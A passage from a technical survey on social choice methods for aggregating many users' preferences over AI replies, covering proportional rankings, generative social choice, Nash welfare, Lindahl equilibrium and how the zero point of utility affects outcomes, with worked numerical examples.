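- **Pairwise proportionality:** if 30% of people prefer one reply to another, about 30% of the output rankings do too.

In each case the required number of rankings is rounded down. The first two standards can each be met for any set of rankings, and Halpern and colleagues give fast algorithms for both. The third is sometimes impossible to meet, but it can always be met when preferences are single-peaked.

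Pairwise proportionality also allows outcomes that the other standards rule out. In one of the paper's examples, two of four people rank the options 1, 2, 3, one ranks them 2, 3, 1 and one ranks them 3, 1, 2. The two output rankings 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2 are pairwise proportional, but neither puts option 1 first, although half the people do. Either of the other standards would be a better target for a system that acts on first choices.

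### Representative statements and simulated people

Committee rules normally start from a fixed list of candidates. In *generative social choice*, a language model writes the candidates. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to summarise public opinion in a few statements. The model predicts how well a given statement captures a person's view, and it writes statements that a given set of people would agree with.

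With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The process looks for the statement with the highest utility for its 20th most satisfied person, assigns it to the 20 people it suits best, and repeats with the remaining 80. If the model performs both tasks perfectly, the result satisfies *balanced justified representation*. This means there is no group of 20 people, statement and utility level for which the statement would give everyone in the group at least that level while their assigned statements all give them less.

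The balance is meant to stop a small group from taking up too much of the summary. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite view, a summary with one statement for each view would satisfy ordinary justified representation but make opinion look evenly divided.

Fish and colleagues collected views on abortion policy from 100 US residents and produced five statements. They then surveyed 100 different residents and matched 20 of them to each statement. In this second group, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented.

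*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that language models predict people's preferences poorly on contested topics, where such a method would be most useful. The abortion trial is some evidence against this, because the topic is contested and the final ratings came from people. But it was only one trial, and the proof of fair representation still depends on accurate predictions.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extend the proof to models that make errors. The guarantee weakens gradually as errors grow, and the process doesn't require the size of the errors as an input. The paper also limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements, so that a large group can have a longer statement. On three sets of drug reviews and one public consultation, the system left fewer groups with a justified complaint than simpler methods did. In the consultation,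 5% of the alternative statements tested would have given some group such a complaint, compared with 37% for a method that clustered people by the similarity of their texts. But GPT-4o estimated all the utilities in this test, and its estimates agreed only weakly with those the system used to choose the statements.

These methods call a language model many times, so they are too slow for a chatbot that must answer immediately. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that answers contentious questions by consulting simulations of individual people. The system might have thousands of simulations but time to consult only ten.

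Their method resembles equal shares. Each simulated person starts with a budget of 1, and a place among the k answers costs n/k. The standard for approving an answer starts high and gradually falls. An answer gets a place when the people who approve it can jointly pay for it. To save time, the system first uses a small model to predict roughly where each simulated person's answer would lie on a map of opinions. It then selects k people from the predictions and generates only their answers.

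The number of simulations needed grows only with the logarithm of the population. By Kraiczy and colleagues' formula, simulating about 9,000 randomly chosen people is enough to choose ten answers on behalf of 8 billion, with a 95% probability that the proportionality guarantee holds. The guarantee is approximate, since a group may need to be four percentage points larger than exact proportionality would require, and its answers may fit its views less closely. The guarantee also assumes that the simulations are accurate.

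In tests on political questions and personal advice, the method gave proportional results more often than random selection or standard clustering, for every number of answers from three to ten. It became less reliable as the number of answers grew, probably because smaller groups are then entitled to representation and prediction errors matter more. The tests measured how well the answers represented simulated people and didn't check them against real people's views.

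One test question was whether pension fund managers may consider ethics or politics when they invest. About 80% of the simulated people said yes. With four answers, a group must make up 25% of the people to be guaranteed one, so all four can come from the 80%. With five answers, the threshold falls to 20%, about the size of the dissenting group. The developer who sets the number of answers therefore also decides how large a minority must be to be guaranteed one.

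## Maximise the product of users' utilities

In the 70/30 example, the mixture of 25% X and 75% M, which improved on random dictatorship, also has the highest per-user Nash welfare, the product of all 100 users' utilities. This product doesn't include groups or their shares as terms, so it isn't obvious why maximising it should treat groups in proportion to their size. The rule was originally proposed as a solution to a bargaining problem.

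### Nash's bargaining problem

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) asks what two rational people should expect to gain when they can cooperate in several ways and neither can impose anything on the other. In its example, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains: Bill gives Jack everything except the box and gets everything of Jack's except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56.

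Nash set each person's utility to 0 for the outcome in which they don't cooperate. Otherwise he treated the scales as arbitrary, so Jack's gain could just as well be 50 as 5. He assumed that the two can also agree on lotteries, and he placed three conditions on the solution:

- **Efficiency:** no other available outcome is better for both people.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping the two people leaves the set of available utilities unchanged, both gain the same amount.
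- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if some outcomes become unavailable but the solution is still available, it remains the solution.

Only the outcome with the highest product meets all three. To prove this, Nash rescaled the utilities so that the highest product is at (1, 1). No available outcome can then have a total utility above 2. If (1.8, 0.4) were available, a lottery with a 10% chance of it and a 90% chance of (1, 1) would give (1.08, 0.94), whose product is about 1.02, above the maximum of 1. So every available outcome fits inside a symmetric square with one side on the line where the utilities add up to 2. If everything in the square were available, symmetry and efficiency would make (1, 1) the solution. By independence, removing the extra outcomes leaves (1, 1) as the solution.

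Independence does most of the work, because the other two conditions settle only symmetric cases. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) describes it as crucial to Nash's result and the subject of enormous discussion. (Arrow's condition of the same name concerns which parts of voters' rankings a rule may use, whereas Nash's concerns what happens when outcomes drop out.)

The best-known alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, violates independence. As Moulin explains, it gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could have gained. In the 70/30 example, every user could gain at most 1, so it chooses M all the time. If Y becomes unavailable, the most a minority user could gain falls to 0.6. The solution then changes to 29% X and 71% M, which lowers each minority user's utility from 0.6 to 0.43, even though it never chose Y. Under the product rule, losing Y changes nothing.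 A defender of Kalai–Smorodinsky could reply that the minority has a weaker claim after losing its best prospect. The solution also ignores group sizes in this example. With Y available, it would still choose M if the minority were a single user.

### From bargaining to social welfare

Nash was describing rational expectations, and he justified symmetry by equal bargaining skill. That doesn't show that the result is fair. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, used the product to rank outcomes for a whole society. In place of a breakdown in talks they assume an "origin", one of the worst states for everybody, and measure utility from there. (Choosing a different zero point can change the ranking.)

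Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026), in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, list the four axioms that single out the product:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher.
- **Anonymity:** it doesn't matter which user has which preferences.
- **Continuity:** tiny changes in utility don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the ranking of two outcomes depends only on users' preferences over lotteries involving those two and the origin, whatever the outcomes are.

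Independence is again the most powerful axiom. Suppose a user is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of the origin. Then B is worth 60% as much as A to that user. We can learn only this ratio from the user's choices between lotteries, because someone who cared ten times as much about both outcomes would make the same choices. Society's ranking can therefore depend only on such ratios.

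For utilities above zero, anonymity then leads to ranking outcomes by the product of utilities. Suppose that doubling Ann's utility and halving Bob's were an improvement. Since only ratios matter, it would be an improvement from any starting point. By anonymity, halving Ann's utility and doubling Bob's would be an improvement too. Making both changes returns Ann and Bob to their original utilities, and an outcome can't be better than itself. The same argument shows that the first change can't make things worse, so it must be neutral. The argument works for any factor, and a chain of such changes connects any two outcomes with the same product, so those outcomes are equally good. Pareto optimality then ranks higher products above lower ones.

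### Percentages instead of units

If one user's utilities all triple, the product triples for every outcome and the ranking stays the same. Moulin reports that the product is the only collective utility function whose ranking is unaffected by rescaling each user's utilities separately, just as the sum is the only one whose ranking is unaffected by adding a different constant to each user's utilities. The product therefore needs a meaningful zero for each user but no common unit.

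This is useful when nobody can compare different people's units of utility. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) proposes long-run Nash welfare as the goal for sharing resources such as highway priority lanes, where one driver's urgency may not be comparable with another's.

The product values a user's gain by its percentage size. A 1% gain in utility adds ln 1.01, or about 0.00995, to the sum of logarithms, whoever receives it. A rise from 0.1 to 0.101 therefore counts as much as a rise from 0.9 to 0.909, although the second is nine times as large in absolute terms.

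Ignoring the units can also be a mistake. Moulin imagines five sinking boats and a rescuer who can reach only one. The product is highest if the rescuer picks each boat with a probability proportional to the number of people aboard. Moulin thinks everyone would go to the fullest boat. With boats of 60 and 40 people, the proportional lottery saves 52 people on average instead of 60. He finds proportional shares sensible when people with different tastes share a radio. If the stations carry news from the listeners' home towns, which he treats as a need, he prefers equal time for each station.

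### The optimality condition

The fairness properties of the product rule all follow from one inequality. Let Uᵢ be user i's utility under the mixture with the highest product, and let uᵢ(a) be the utility that user i gets from option a. Suppose we move a small fraction ε of the mixture to option a and shrink everything else in proportion. User i's utility becomes

(1 − ε)Uᵢ + ε uᵢ(a),

which is a proportional change of ε(uᵢ(a)/Uᵢ − 1). For small ε, the sum of the n users' logarithms changes by about

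ε × (Σ uᵢ(a)/Uᵢ − n).

At the maximum, no such move can raise the sum. So for every option a,

Σ uᵢ(a)/Uᵢ ≤ n.

The two sides are equal for any option the mixture uses, because if the left side were smaller, using that option less would raise the product.

If the inequality holds for every option, that also proves the mixture is optimal. The inequality then holds for every rival mixture too, because a rival's sum is a weighted average of the sums for its options. So the ratios of users' utilities under the rival to their current utilities average at most 1. Non-negative numbers that average at most 1 have a product of at most 1, so the rival can't give a higher product of utilities.

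The condition can be read as a weighted vote in which each user's support for an option is divided by the utility they already get from the mixture. The mixture is optimal when every option in use has the same total weighted support and no unused option has more.

### The 70/30 example solved

If the mixture contains only X and M, and M plays for a share m of the time, majority users get 1 − 0.4m and minority users get 0.6m. The sum of logarithms is

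70 ln(1 − 0.4m) + 30 ln(0.6m).

Setting its derivative to zero gives 28/(1 − 0.4m) = 30/m, so 40m = 30 and m = 0.75. The utilities are 0.7 and 0.45. The optimality condition shows that adding Y can't help:

| Option | uᵢ(a)/Uᵢ for each of the 70 | uᵢ(a)/Uᵢ for each of the 30 | Sum over 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/0.7 = 1.43 | 0 | 100 |
| M | 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 | 0.6/0.45 = 1.33 | 100 |
| Y | 0 | 1/0.45 = 2.22 | 66.7 |

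X and M both reach exactly 100, and Y falls short. The next table compares the result with those of the earlier rules.

| Outcome | Each of the 70 | Each of the 30 | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X always (average utility, voting) | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| M always (worst-off) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 70% X, 30% Y (random dictatorship) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 25% X, 75% M (product) | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.625 | 0.61 |

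Every minority user is better off than under random dictatorship, and nobody is worse off. Compared with playing M all the time, majority users gain 0.1 each and minority users lose 0.15 each.

The result depends on how much the compromise M is worth to each user. Below 0.5, the product rule doesn't use M and plays X 70% of the time and Y 30%. At 0.7 or above, it plays only M. Between those values, each majority user's utility stays at 0.7 while each minority user's rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The other rules switch abruptly. The worst-off rule plays only M once M is worth more than 0.5, and the average rule switches from only X to only M at 0.7.

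The rule still responds to how strongly each person prefers one option to another. Tripling all of the minority's utilities changes nothing. But if only their utility for Y triples and M stays at 0.6, Y's sum rises to 30 × 3/0.45 = 200, so the old mixture is no longer optimal and the rule moves to 70% X and 30% Y. M is now a poor compromise for the minority, who value it at 0.6 and Y at 3.

### Guarantees for groups

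Aziz and colleagues prove two guarantees for the product rule that are stronger than unanimous fair share, which protects only people with identical preferences.

*Core fair share* covers any group of users, however mixed their preferences. Imagine that s of the n users take control of s/n of the decision, choose a mixture z for that part, and count the rest as worth nothing. They have a valid objection if this makes at least one of them better off and none of them worse off. No group has a valid objection under the product rule. If one did, (s/n) × uᵢ(z) would be at least Uᵢ for each member and higher for someone. The ratio uᵢ(z)/Uᵢ would then be at least n/s for each of the s members and higher for one, so the group's ratios would add up to more than n. Since no utility is negative, the sum over all users would also be more than n, which the optimality condition rules out.

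In the 70/30 example, every other outcome in the table fails this test. If X always plays, the 30 users can object, because controlling 30% of the time would give them 0.3 instead of 0. If M always plays, the 70 users can object, because they could get 0.7 instead of 0.6. All 100 users can object together to random dictatorship.

However, any mixture of X and M with between 25% and 50% X also satisfies core fair share. The product rule picks 25%, the best of these for the minority. At 50%, the majority gets 0.8 and the minority 0.3, so a majority user could accept core fair share and still want another rule.

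*Average fair share* applies when users either like or dislike each option, with utilities of 1 and 0. It requires that if s users all like some option a, their average utility is at least s/n. Each of these users has uᵢ(a) = 1, so by the optimality condition their values of 1/Uᵢ add up to at most n and average at most n/s. By Cauchy's inequality, the average of a set of positive numbers is at least 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals, so the users' average utility is at least s/n.

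In the earlier example of five radio listeners, the conditional utilitarian rule wasted some airtime. Three of the listeners like pop and two like rock, and some also like jazz or news. Average fair share requires an average utility of at least 0.6 for the pop fans and 0.4 for the rock fans. Only a mixture of 60% pop and 40% rock achieves both, and the product rule chooses it. This mixture wastes no airtime, and the rock fans keep control of their 40%. The earlier improvement on the conditional utilitarian rule, with 70% pop, cut their share to 30%.

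Moulin (2024) notes in *Fair Mixing and participatory democracy* that neither guarantee implies the other. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, the first of four users likes only a, the second likes a and b, the third likes only b, and the fourth likes only c. A mixture of 35% a, 35% b and 30% c satisfies average fair share. But the first three users control 75% of the decision, and by splitting that equally between a and b, they could raise their utilities from 0.35, 0.70 and 0.35 to 0.375, 0.75 and 0.375.

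Brandl and colleagues cite a proof that, among rules that maximise a sum of some function of each user's utility, only the one that uses the logarithm guarantees group fair share. If X and Y were the only options in the 70/30 example, maximising the power mean introduced earlier would play X 84% of the time with a = 1/2 and 60% with a = −1. Only a = 0, which is the product rule, gives the proportional 70%. In general, when groups have no liked options in common, proportional shares are optimal only if the value of a small increase in someone's utility is inversely proportional to the utility they already have, and the logarithm is the function with that property.

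### A market with personal prices

Economists also describe this mixture as a *Lindahl equilibrium*. Suppose each of the 100 users has an imaginary dollar, playing an option all the time costs $100, and each user faces personal prices for the options. In equilibrium, every user would spend their dollar on the same mixture, and the users' prices for each option in it add up to its full cost. An option whose prices add up to less than its cost gets no time.

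Fain, Goel and Munagala proved in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (2016) that when utilities are linear, as they are for mixtures, this equilibrium is the outcome that maximises the sum of logarithms. In the 70/30 example, the ratios in the table can serve as the prices. A majority user pays $1.43 for full-time X and 86 cents for full-time M, while a minority user pays $1.33 for M and $2.22 for Y. All 100 users cover the $100 cost of M, but Y's supporters offer only $66.67 for Y.

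At these prices, each majority user spends 36 cents on X and 64 cents on M, and each minority user spends the whole dollar on M. The 70 majority users therefore pay for all of X's time and 45 of M's 75 percentage points, and the 30 minority users pay for the other 30 points. No user spends money on an option they get nothing from. Under random dictatorship, the majority spends all its money on X and the minority all its money on Y, so they never pool it for M.

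The equivalence can fail if utility isn't linear. Fain and colleagues consider groups that each care about one project, with utility equal to the project's funding raised to a power between 0 and 1. If two groups are the same size and their powers are 0.8 and 0.4, a fair division of control would give each project half the money, but maximising the product gives the first project two thirds. The second project gets less because the same percentage increase in funding raises its group's utility by a smaller percentage.

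### Seats and whole projects

Proportional approval voting (PAV) resembles the product rule because its score for a voter with k approved winners is roughly ln k + 0.58. For seven winners, the exact score is 2.59 and the approximation is 2.52. In both rules, a voter's next gain counts in roughly inverse proportion to what the voter already has. But PAV gives a score of 0 to a voter with no approved winners, whereas the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

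PAV has trouble with shared candidates because each candidate can fill only one seat. The product rule has similar trouble when options have limits. Suppose the seats in Phragmén's example are divisible, but no candidate can have more than one. The candidate shared by all voters gets a full seat. The product rule then divides the other four seats into 3.5 for the party with 3,000 voters and 0.5 for the party with 1,000, instead of 3 and 1. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) reports that, when the funding for each project is capped, the product rule loses its fairness properties and no longer matches Lindahl equilibrium. The proof above depends on being able to move more of the mixture to any option, which a limit can prevent.

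A fair fractional result may not correspond to any actual committee, because a committee must consist of whole candidates. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) uses a fractional version of the product rule and its prices to prove that a committee in the core always exists for elections with up to eight voters.

In real city budgets, the choice between these objectives may matter less than in theory. Fain and colleagues studied seven elections with 200 to 3,000 voters. They found approximate core solutions with a numerical method designed for projects of limited size, then rounded them to whole projects. In almost every election, this funded the same projects as maximising total utility. In Boston, for example, both methods led to the same projects under a $1 million budget. Fain and colleagues suggest this may be because voters' preferences were roughly independent. The two methods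 would differ more if a large minority wanted completely different projects from the majority.

### Voluntary contributions

When people pay into a common fund voluntarily, an unfair rule for dividing it can cause them to leave. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*, use this to argue for the product rule. Italian taxpayers can direct 0.5% of their income tax to an organisation of their choice, and in 2017 more than 10 million did so, directing over €300 million in total. Each can name only one organisation, although many would probably be happy to support several. If taxpayers could list all the organisations they approve of, maximising total utility would give all the money to the most popular one, and everyone who disapproved of it would have a reason to opt out.

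In their version of the product rule, each person's utility is raised to the power of their contribution. Someone who gives €100 therefore has as much influence as ten people who give €10 each, which differs from counting each user once. They prove three properties:

- The result is efficient, so no other division of the fund would make some contributors better off without hurting another.
- Each person's money goes only to projects that the person finds acceptable.
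- If someone contributes an extra euro, the projects they find acceptable receive at least one euro more in total.

They know of no other rule that is efficient and has the third property for any number of projects.

In one example, two people contribute €1 each. The first gets 1 unit of utility per euro spent on project A and none from project B, while the second gets 1 from A and 3 from B. The product rule gives €1.50 to A and €0.50 to B. The first person's euro all goes to A, and the second person's is split equally between the two projects. Maximising total utility would put both euros into B, so the first person would get nothing and would do better to keep the money.

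The second person might still complain that half of their euro goes to a project they like only a third as much as B. The guarantee only requires that the project be acceptable to them. Brandl and colleagues prove that no efficient rule can always spend each person's money only on their favourites.

They also describe a simple way to compute the result, in which everyone repeatedly divides their contribution among the projects in proportion to the utility they currently get from each. If the four colleagues who share a radio, three of whom like news, start with equal time for each station, news goes from 33% to 50%, 58% and 62% in the first three rounds, and approaches 64%. Ana, who likes only jazz and rock, ends up with a utility of 0.36, between the 0.25 she gets from the conditional utilitarian rule and the 0.5 she gets from leximin. The exact share for news is (1 + √17)/8, so a computer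 can only approximate it, though to any precision.

Under this rule, a project's share can fall because one more voter approves it, as Brandl and colleagues show in the other work on distribution rules. The smallest example has nine voters and four projects, and they hadn't found any large falls.

### Private goods are a different problem

The product rule is also popular for dividing private goods, such as an inheritance, where each person receives their own items. Ahmed and Ghasemi cite a result that it satisfies *envy-freeness up to one good*, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's bundle after removing one suitable item from it. This property is uninformative for office music or a city park, because everybody gets the same outcome and there is no other bundle to envy. Fain and colleagues therefore use the core for public decisions.

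For private goods, the product rule corresponds to a market in which everyone faces the same prices and buys different things, whereas in a Lindahl equilibrium each person faces their own prices and everyone chooses the same thing.

Some objections to the product rule also come from cases involving private goods. In one of Moulin's examples, Jones and Smith need two goods, A and B, in different proportions. With 12 units of each good, the product rule gives both people a utility of 8. Adding 12 more units of B raises Jones's utility to 12 but lowers Smith's to 6, even though there is more to share.

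## Where utility is zero, and whether preference data can show it

The product rule measures a gain as a percentage of the utility a user already has. Percentages need a meaningful zero. For example, 20°C isn't twice as warm as 10°C, because 0°C is only the point where water freezes. To apply the rule, a developer has to know which outcome is worth nothing to each user, and they can't learn that from pairwise comparisons between replies.

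### What each rule has to compare

| Rule | What it needs | Changes that never affect its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | Comparable units | Adding a different constant to each user's utilities |
| Worst-off | Comparable levels | Applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities |
| Voting on rankings | Neither | Applying a different increasing function to each user's utilities |
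| Per-user Nash welfare | A zero point for each user | Multiplying each user's utilities by a different positive number |

The average rule has to know whether a gain of 0.6 for one user outweighs a loss of 0.4 for another. The worst-off rule only has to know who is worse off than whom. Suppose M were worth 0.8 to everyone in the 70/30 example, so that its average beats X's by 0.80 to 0.70. Squaring every utility lowers M to 0.64 and leaves X at 0.70, so the average rule switches to X. The worst-off rule still picks M, because squaring doesn't change the order of the utilities. (This holds for single options. With mixtures, the worst-off rule also needs utilities whose expected values make sense.)

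Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, show that total payoff can mislead when players' payoffs have no common unit. In their two-player game, tripling one player's payoffs changes nobody's behaviour, but it raises the best possible total from 6/4 to 13/8 of the total that the players reach on their own, so selfish play looks less efficient. The same ratio for Nash welfare stays at 9/4. They measure each player's payoff from a baseline in which nobody gets any of the resource. That baseline is easy to identify when people share road space or electricity, but harder to define for a reply about grief.

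*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) also considers the weaker requirement that adding the same constant to everyone's utilities should leave the ranking of outcomes unchanged. For example, a fee might lower every user's utility by the same amount whatever the decision. The average and worst-off rules meet this requirement, but Nash welfare does not.

### What happens when the zero moves

Suppose we add a constant c to every utility in the 70/30 example. If X has a share x of the time and M has the rest, the sum of logarithms is

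70 ln(0.6 + 0.4x + c) + 30 ln(0.6 − 0.6x + c).

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = (0.6 + c)/2.4, capped at 1. The table shows the result, with utilities on the original scale.

| Constant c | Share of X | Each of the 70 | Each of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| 1.8 or more | 100% | 1 | 0 |

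When c is 1.8 or more, Nash welfare agrees with the average rule. A large constant places zero far below all the options, so everyone's utilities are proportionally close and an extra unit is a similar percentage gain for each person. As c falls towards −0.6, Nash welfare approaches choosing M all the time, as the worst-off rule does. The same preferences and formula can therefore give the worst-off rule's answer, the average rule's answer or anything in between, depending on c. If the developer must choose one option outright, Nash welfare switches from M to X as c rises past about 0.67.

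The guarantees for groups also weaken. At c = 0.6, the minority gets exactly the 0.3 it could get by controlling 30% of the time, and with a higher constant it gets less. Core fair share still holds on the new scale, but its benchmark is now an outcome in which the minority controls 30% of the time and gets the new, much worse zero for the other 70%.

Comparisons can't show where a person's utility is zero, because a constant c added to all of that person's utilities cancels out of every difference. Any number of comparisons would fit c = 0 and c = 1.8 equally well. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons do give utilities a common unit, as long as everyone answers with the same consistency. This helps only the average rule, because Nash welfare doesn't need a common unit.

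### A constant chosen in advance

Zhong and colleagues set the zero by assumption. They model a party's utility for a reply as a weighted sum of the reply's features plus a constant, C₀, which is the same for every party. A party is a person or a group whose comparisons the developer keeps together. C₀ must exceed the largest absolute value the weighted sum can take under their bounds, so that every utility is positive. They acknowledge that other values of C₀ may select other policies.

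A cautious choice of C₀ can change which mixture is best. Suppose the weighted sums in the 70/30 example run from −0.5 to 0.5. A constant just above 0.5 gives almost exactly the original utilities. A developer who is unsure of the range might choose 1.5 instead, only to avoid taking the logarithm of a negative number. This adds 1 to everybody's original utility and moves the best mixture from 25% X to 67% X.

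Given C₀, their method has four steps:

1. Fit all the parties' comparisons together with the Bradley–Terry model. The parties share a small set of traits that matter to people, and each party has its own weights on those traits.
2. For each party, work out the range of weights that is plausible given the data.
3. Score every policy by its Nash welfare under the least favourable weights in those ranges, so that a policy can't win because of a lucky estimate.
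4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

With probability 1 − δ, the chosen policy's Nash welfare (as a geometric mean) falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

C* × √[(r² + (d r² log d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n].

n is the number of comparisons per party, M the number of parties, d the number of features and r the number of shared traits. C* is larger when the comparisons contain little information about the replies the best policy would give. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. Sharing traits helps when there are many parties and few traits. With 1,000 features, 1,000 parties, three traits and δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 80, whereas learning each party's weights separately would make it about 1,000. The theorem covers only policies that always give the same reply to a given prompt.

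More data therefore shrinks the estimation error towards zero, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen C₀. Checking for efficiency wouldn't expose the mistake either, because every mixture in the table above is efficient, meaning that no alternative would help one user without hurting another.

The method also requires the developer to record which party made each comparison. In the earlier example, pooling hid the compromise B, which gave everyone a utility of 0.5, while A gave the first half of the users 1 and the second half 0. With separate utilities, B wins on Nash welfare, because 0.5 × 0.5 is more than 1 × 0. Adding the same constant to everyone's utilities doesn't change this, because B's product stays 0.25 higher than A's. But if we add 1 to the second half's utilities only, A scores 1 × 1 = 1 and B scores 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so A wins. Recording who made each comparison therefore doesn't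 settle where each party's utility is zero.

In a simulation of 24 parties in three equal clusters, pooled reward models still had a substantial shortfall in Nash welfare even as the data grew from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. Keeping the parties separate reduced the shortfall at every sample size. These results support keeping the parties separate, but because the simulation used one fixed constant, they are not evidence for any particular zero point for utility.

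### A reference point among the options

A developer can avoid C₀ by defining zero in terms of the options. Zero could be the utility of each user's least favourite option, as it happens to be in the 70/30 example. The developer can find this zero from comparisons if they know which user made each one, because the constant cancels when one option's utility is subtracted from another's.

The drawback is that the result then depends on options nobody wants. If the developer adds a nonsensical reply worth −1 to everyone, every user's zero drops by 1, and X's share rises from 25% to 67% even though that reply is never used.

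*Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) instead sets zero at each user's average over all the options. In the 70/30 example that average is 0.53 for everyone, so the rule chooses M 97% of the time. Copies of an option can shift this zero. With two more copies of Y on the list, the majority's average falls to 0.32 and the minority's rises to 0.72. The rule then chooses M 65% of the time and Y 35%, which cuts the majority's utility from 0.61 to 0.39. As with the Borda count, a developer would first have to decide which replies count as different.

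Ahmed and Ghasemi score each option by comparing it with the user's favourite. They assume that every user has a favourite, an option that the user prefers to each of the others more than half the time. An option's score is twice the chance that the user prefers it to the favourite. The favourite has a 50% chance against itself, so it scores 1. An option that the user would never pick over the favourite scores 0.

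This score needs no constant, but it depends on how noisily people answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model with utilities multiplied by β, an option worse than the favourite by Δ scores 2/(1 + e^(βΔ)). The next table applies this to the 70/30 example, in which M is 0.4 below each person's favourite and the other group's favourite is 1 below it. The underlying utilities are the same in every row.

| β | Chance of picking an option that is better by 1 | Score of M | Score of the other group's favourite | Best mixture by Nash welfare |
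|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 100% X |
| 1 | 73% | 0.80 | 0.54 | 90% X, 10% M |
| 2 | 88% | 0.62 | 0.24 | 65% X, 35% M |
| 3 | 95% | 0.46 | 0.09 | 74% X, 26% Y |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 70% X, 30% Y |

When answers are very noisy, every option has a fair chance of beating the favourite, so nobody appears to lose much and the rule behaves like the average rule. When answers are consistent, every option except the favourite scores close to 0, and the result matches random dictatorship. No value of β gives the 25% X and 75% M that the original utilities imply.

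Users who answer more consistently gain influence. Suppose the majority answers with β = 1 and the minority, more consistently, with β = 10. The minority seems to get almost nothing from X, while the majority seems fairly content with Y, so the best mixture is 35% X and 65% Y. If the two groups swap β values, the best mixture is 100% X. A hurried annotator and a careful one would count differently even if their preferences were equally strong. The average rule has a similar problem when a developer reads consistency as intensity. Nash welfare was supposed to avoid it by ignoring each user's scale, but β multiplies a user's utilities before they go through the logistic curve, which isn't the same as multiplying the scores.

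One could defend the score as measuring only how often a user would accept an option in place of their favourite, not the underlying benefit. Its dependence on noise would then not be an error. But the argument for equal percentage gains would need a new justification, because a 10% rise in the chance of beating a favourite isn't obviously worth the same to every user.

### The cost of learning the scores

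Ahmed and Ghasemi study a system that learns while people are using it. In each round it presents two options, and every user picks one. *Regret* is the total shortfall in Nash welfare over T rounds, compared with using the best mixture from the start. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below a constant times

T^(2/3) × min(K, D)^(1/3),

for K options and D users. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000. When everyone shares one set of preferences, regret can grow only with the logarithm of T, which is about 14 for a million rounds. (Both figures leave out constant factors.)

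The difference arises because the system can learn a user's score for an option only by comparing it with that user's favourite, which may be worthless to everybody else. If so, presenting the favourite reduces the product for that policy to 0. Suppose there are m different favourites, and a good option differs from its rivals by a small amount ε in one user's score. Finding that option takes about m/ε² of these damaging comparisons, while missing it loses about ε in each of the T rounds. The two losses balance when ε is about (m/T)^(1/3), for a total of about T^(2/3) × m^(1/3). Since m can't exceed the number of users or the number of options, the formula uses the smaller of the two.

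They also give two algorithms whose regret grows with T at this rate, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations, both had lower regret than versions that maximise average utility. The bound matters most for systems such as a shared playlist, where users have to listen to whatever the system tries. It matters less when a developer pays annotators to compare replies before release, because users don't receive the bad replies.

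### What richer data can show

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines anonymous forced choices, which can't show whether a 70/30 split comes from firm opinions or from everyone leaning the same way. Asking each person twice separates these cases. Two different annotators disagree 42% of the time in either case, but the same annotator's two answers never differ if opinions are firm and differ 42% of the time if everyone merely leans. Letting people abstain reveals how many have no preference, which forced choices hide. Asking twice assumes that people answer afresh the second time, so annotators who remember their first answer would make opinions look firmer than they are.

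*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) represents each user by a list of weights on a reply's features. It proves that one comparison per user is enough to find the average weights, and so the option with the highest average utility. Either two comparisons per user or a single question about whether the user strongly prefers one reply is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. Intuitively, if a user compares pairs of replies that differ in every possible direction, the average direction from the rejected reply to the preferred one points along the user's weights.

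This is consistent with the proof by Shirali and colleagues that anonymous comparisons can't reliably reveal the ranking by average utility, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Ge and colleagues assume that the developer can construct a comparison in any direction and that every user's weights have the same overall length. The second assumption rules out populations in which a few users care intensely and the rest hardly at all, which were the difficult cases. *Protect the worst-off* described another route, in which each user chooses among three replies. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), rankings of at least three replies are necessary to identify different types of user, but under the assumptions of Ge and colleagues, two comparisons by the same person are enough.

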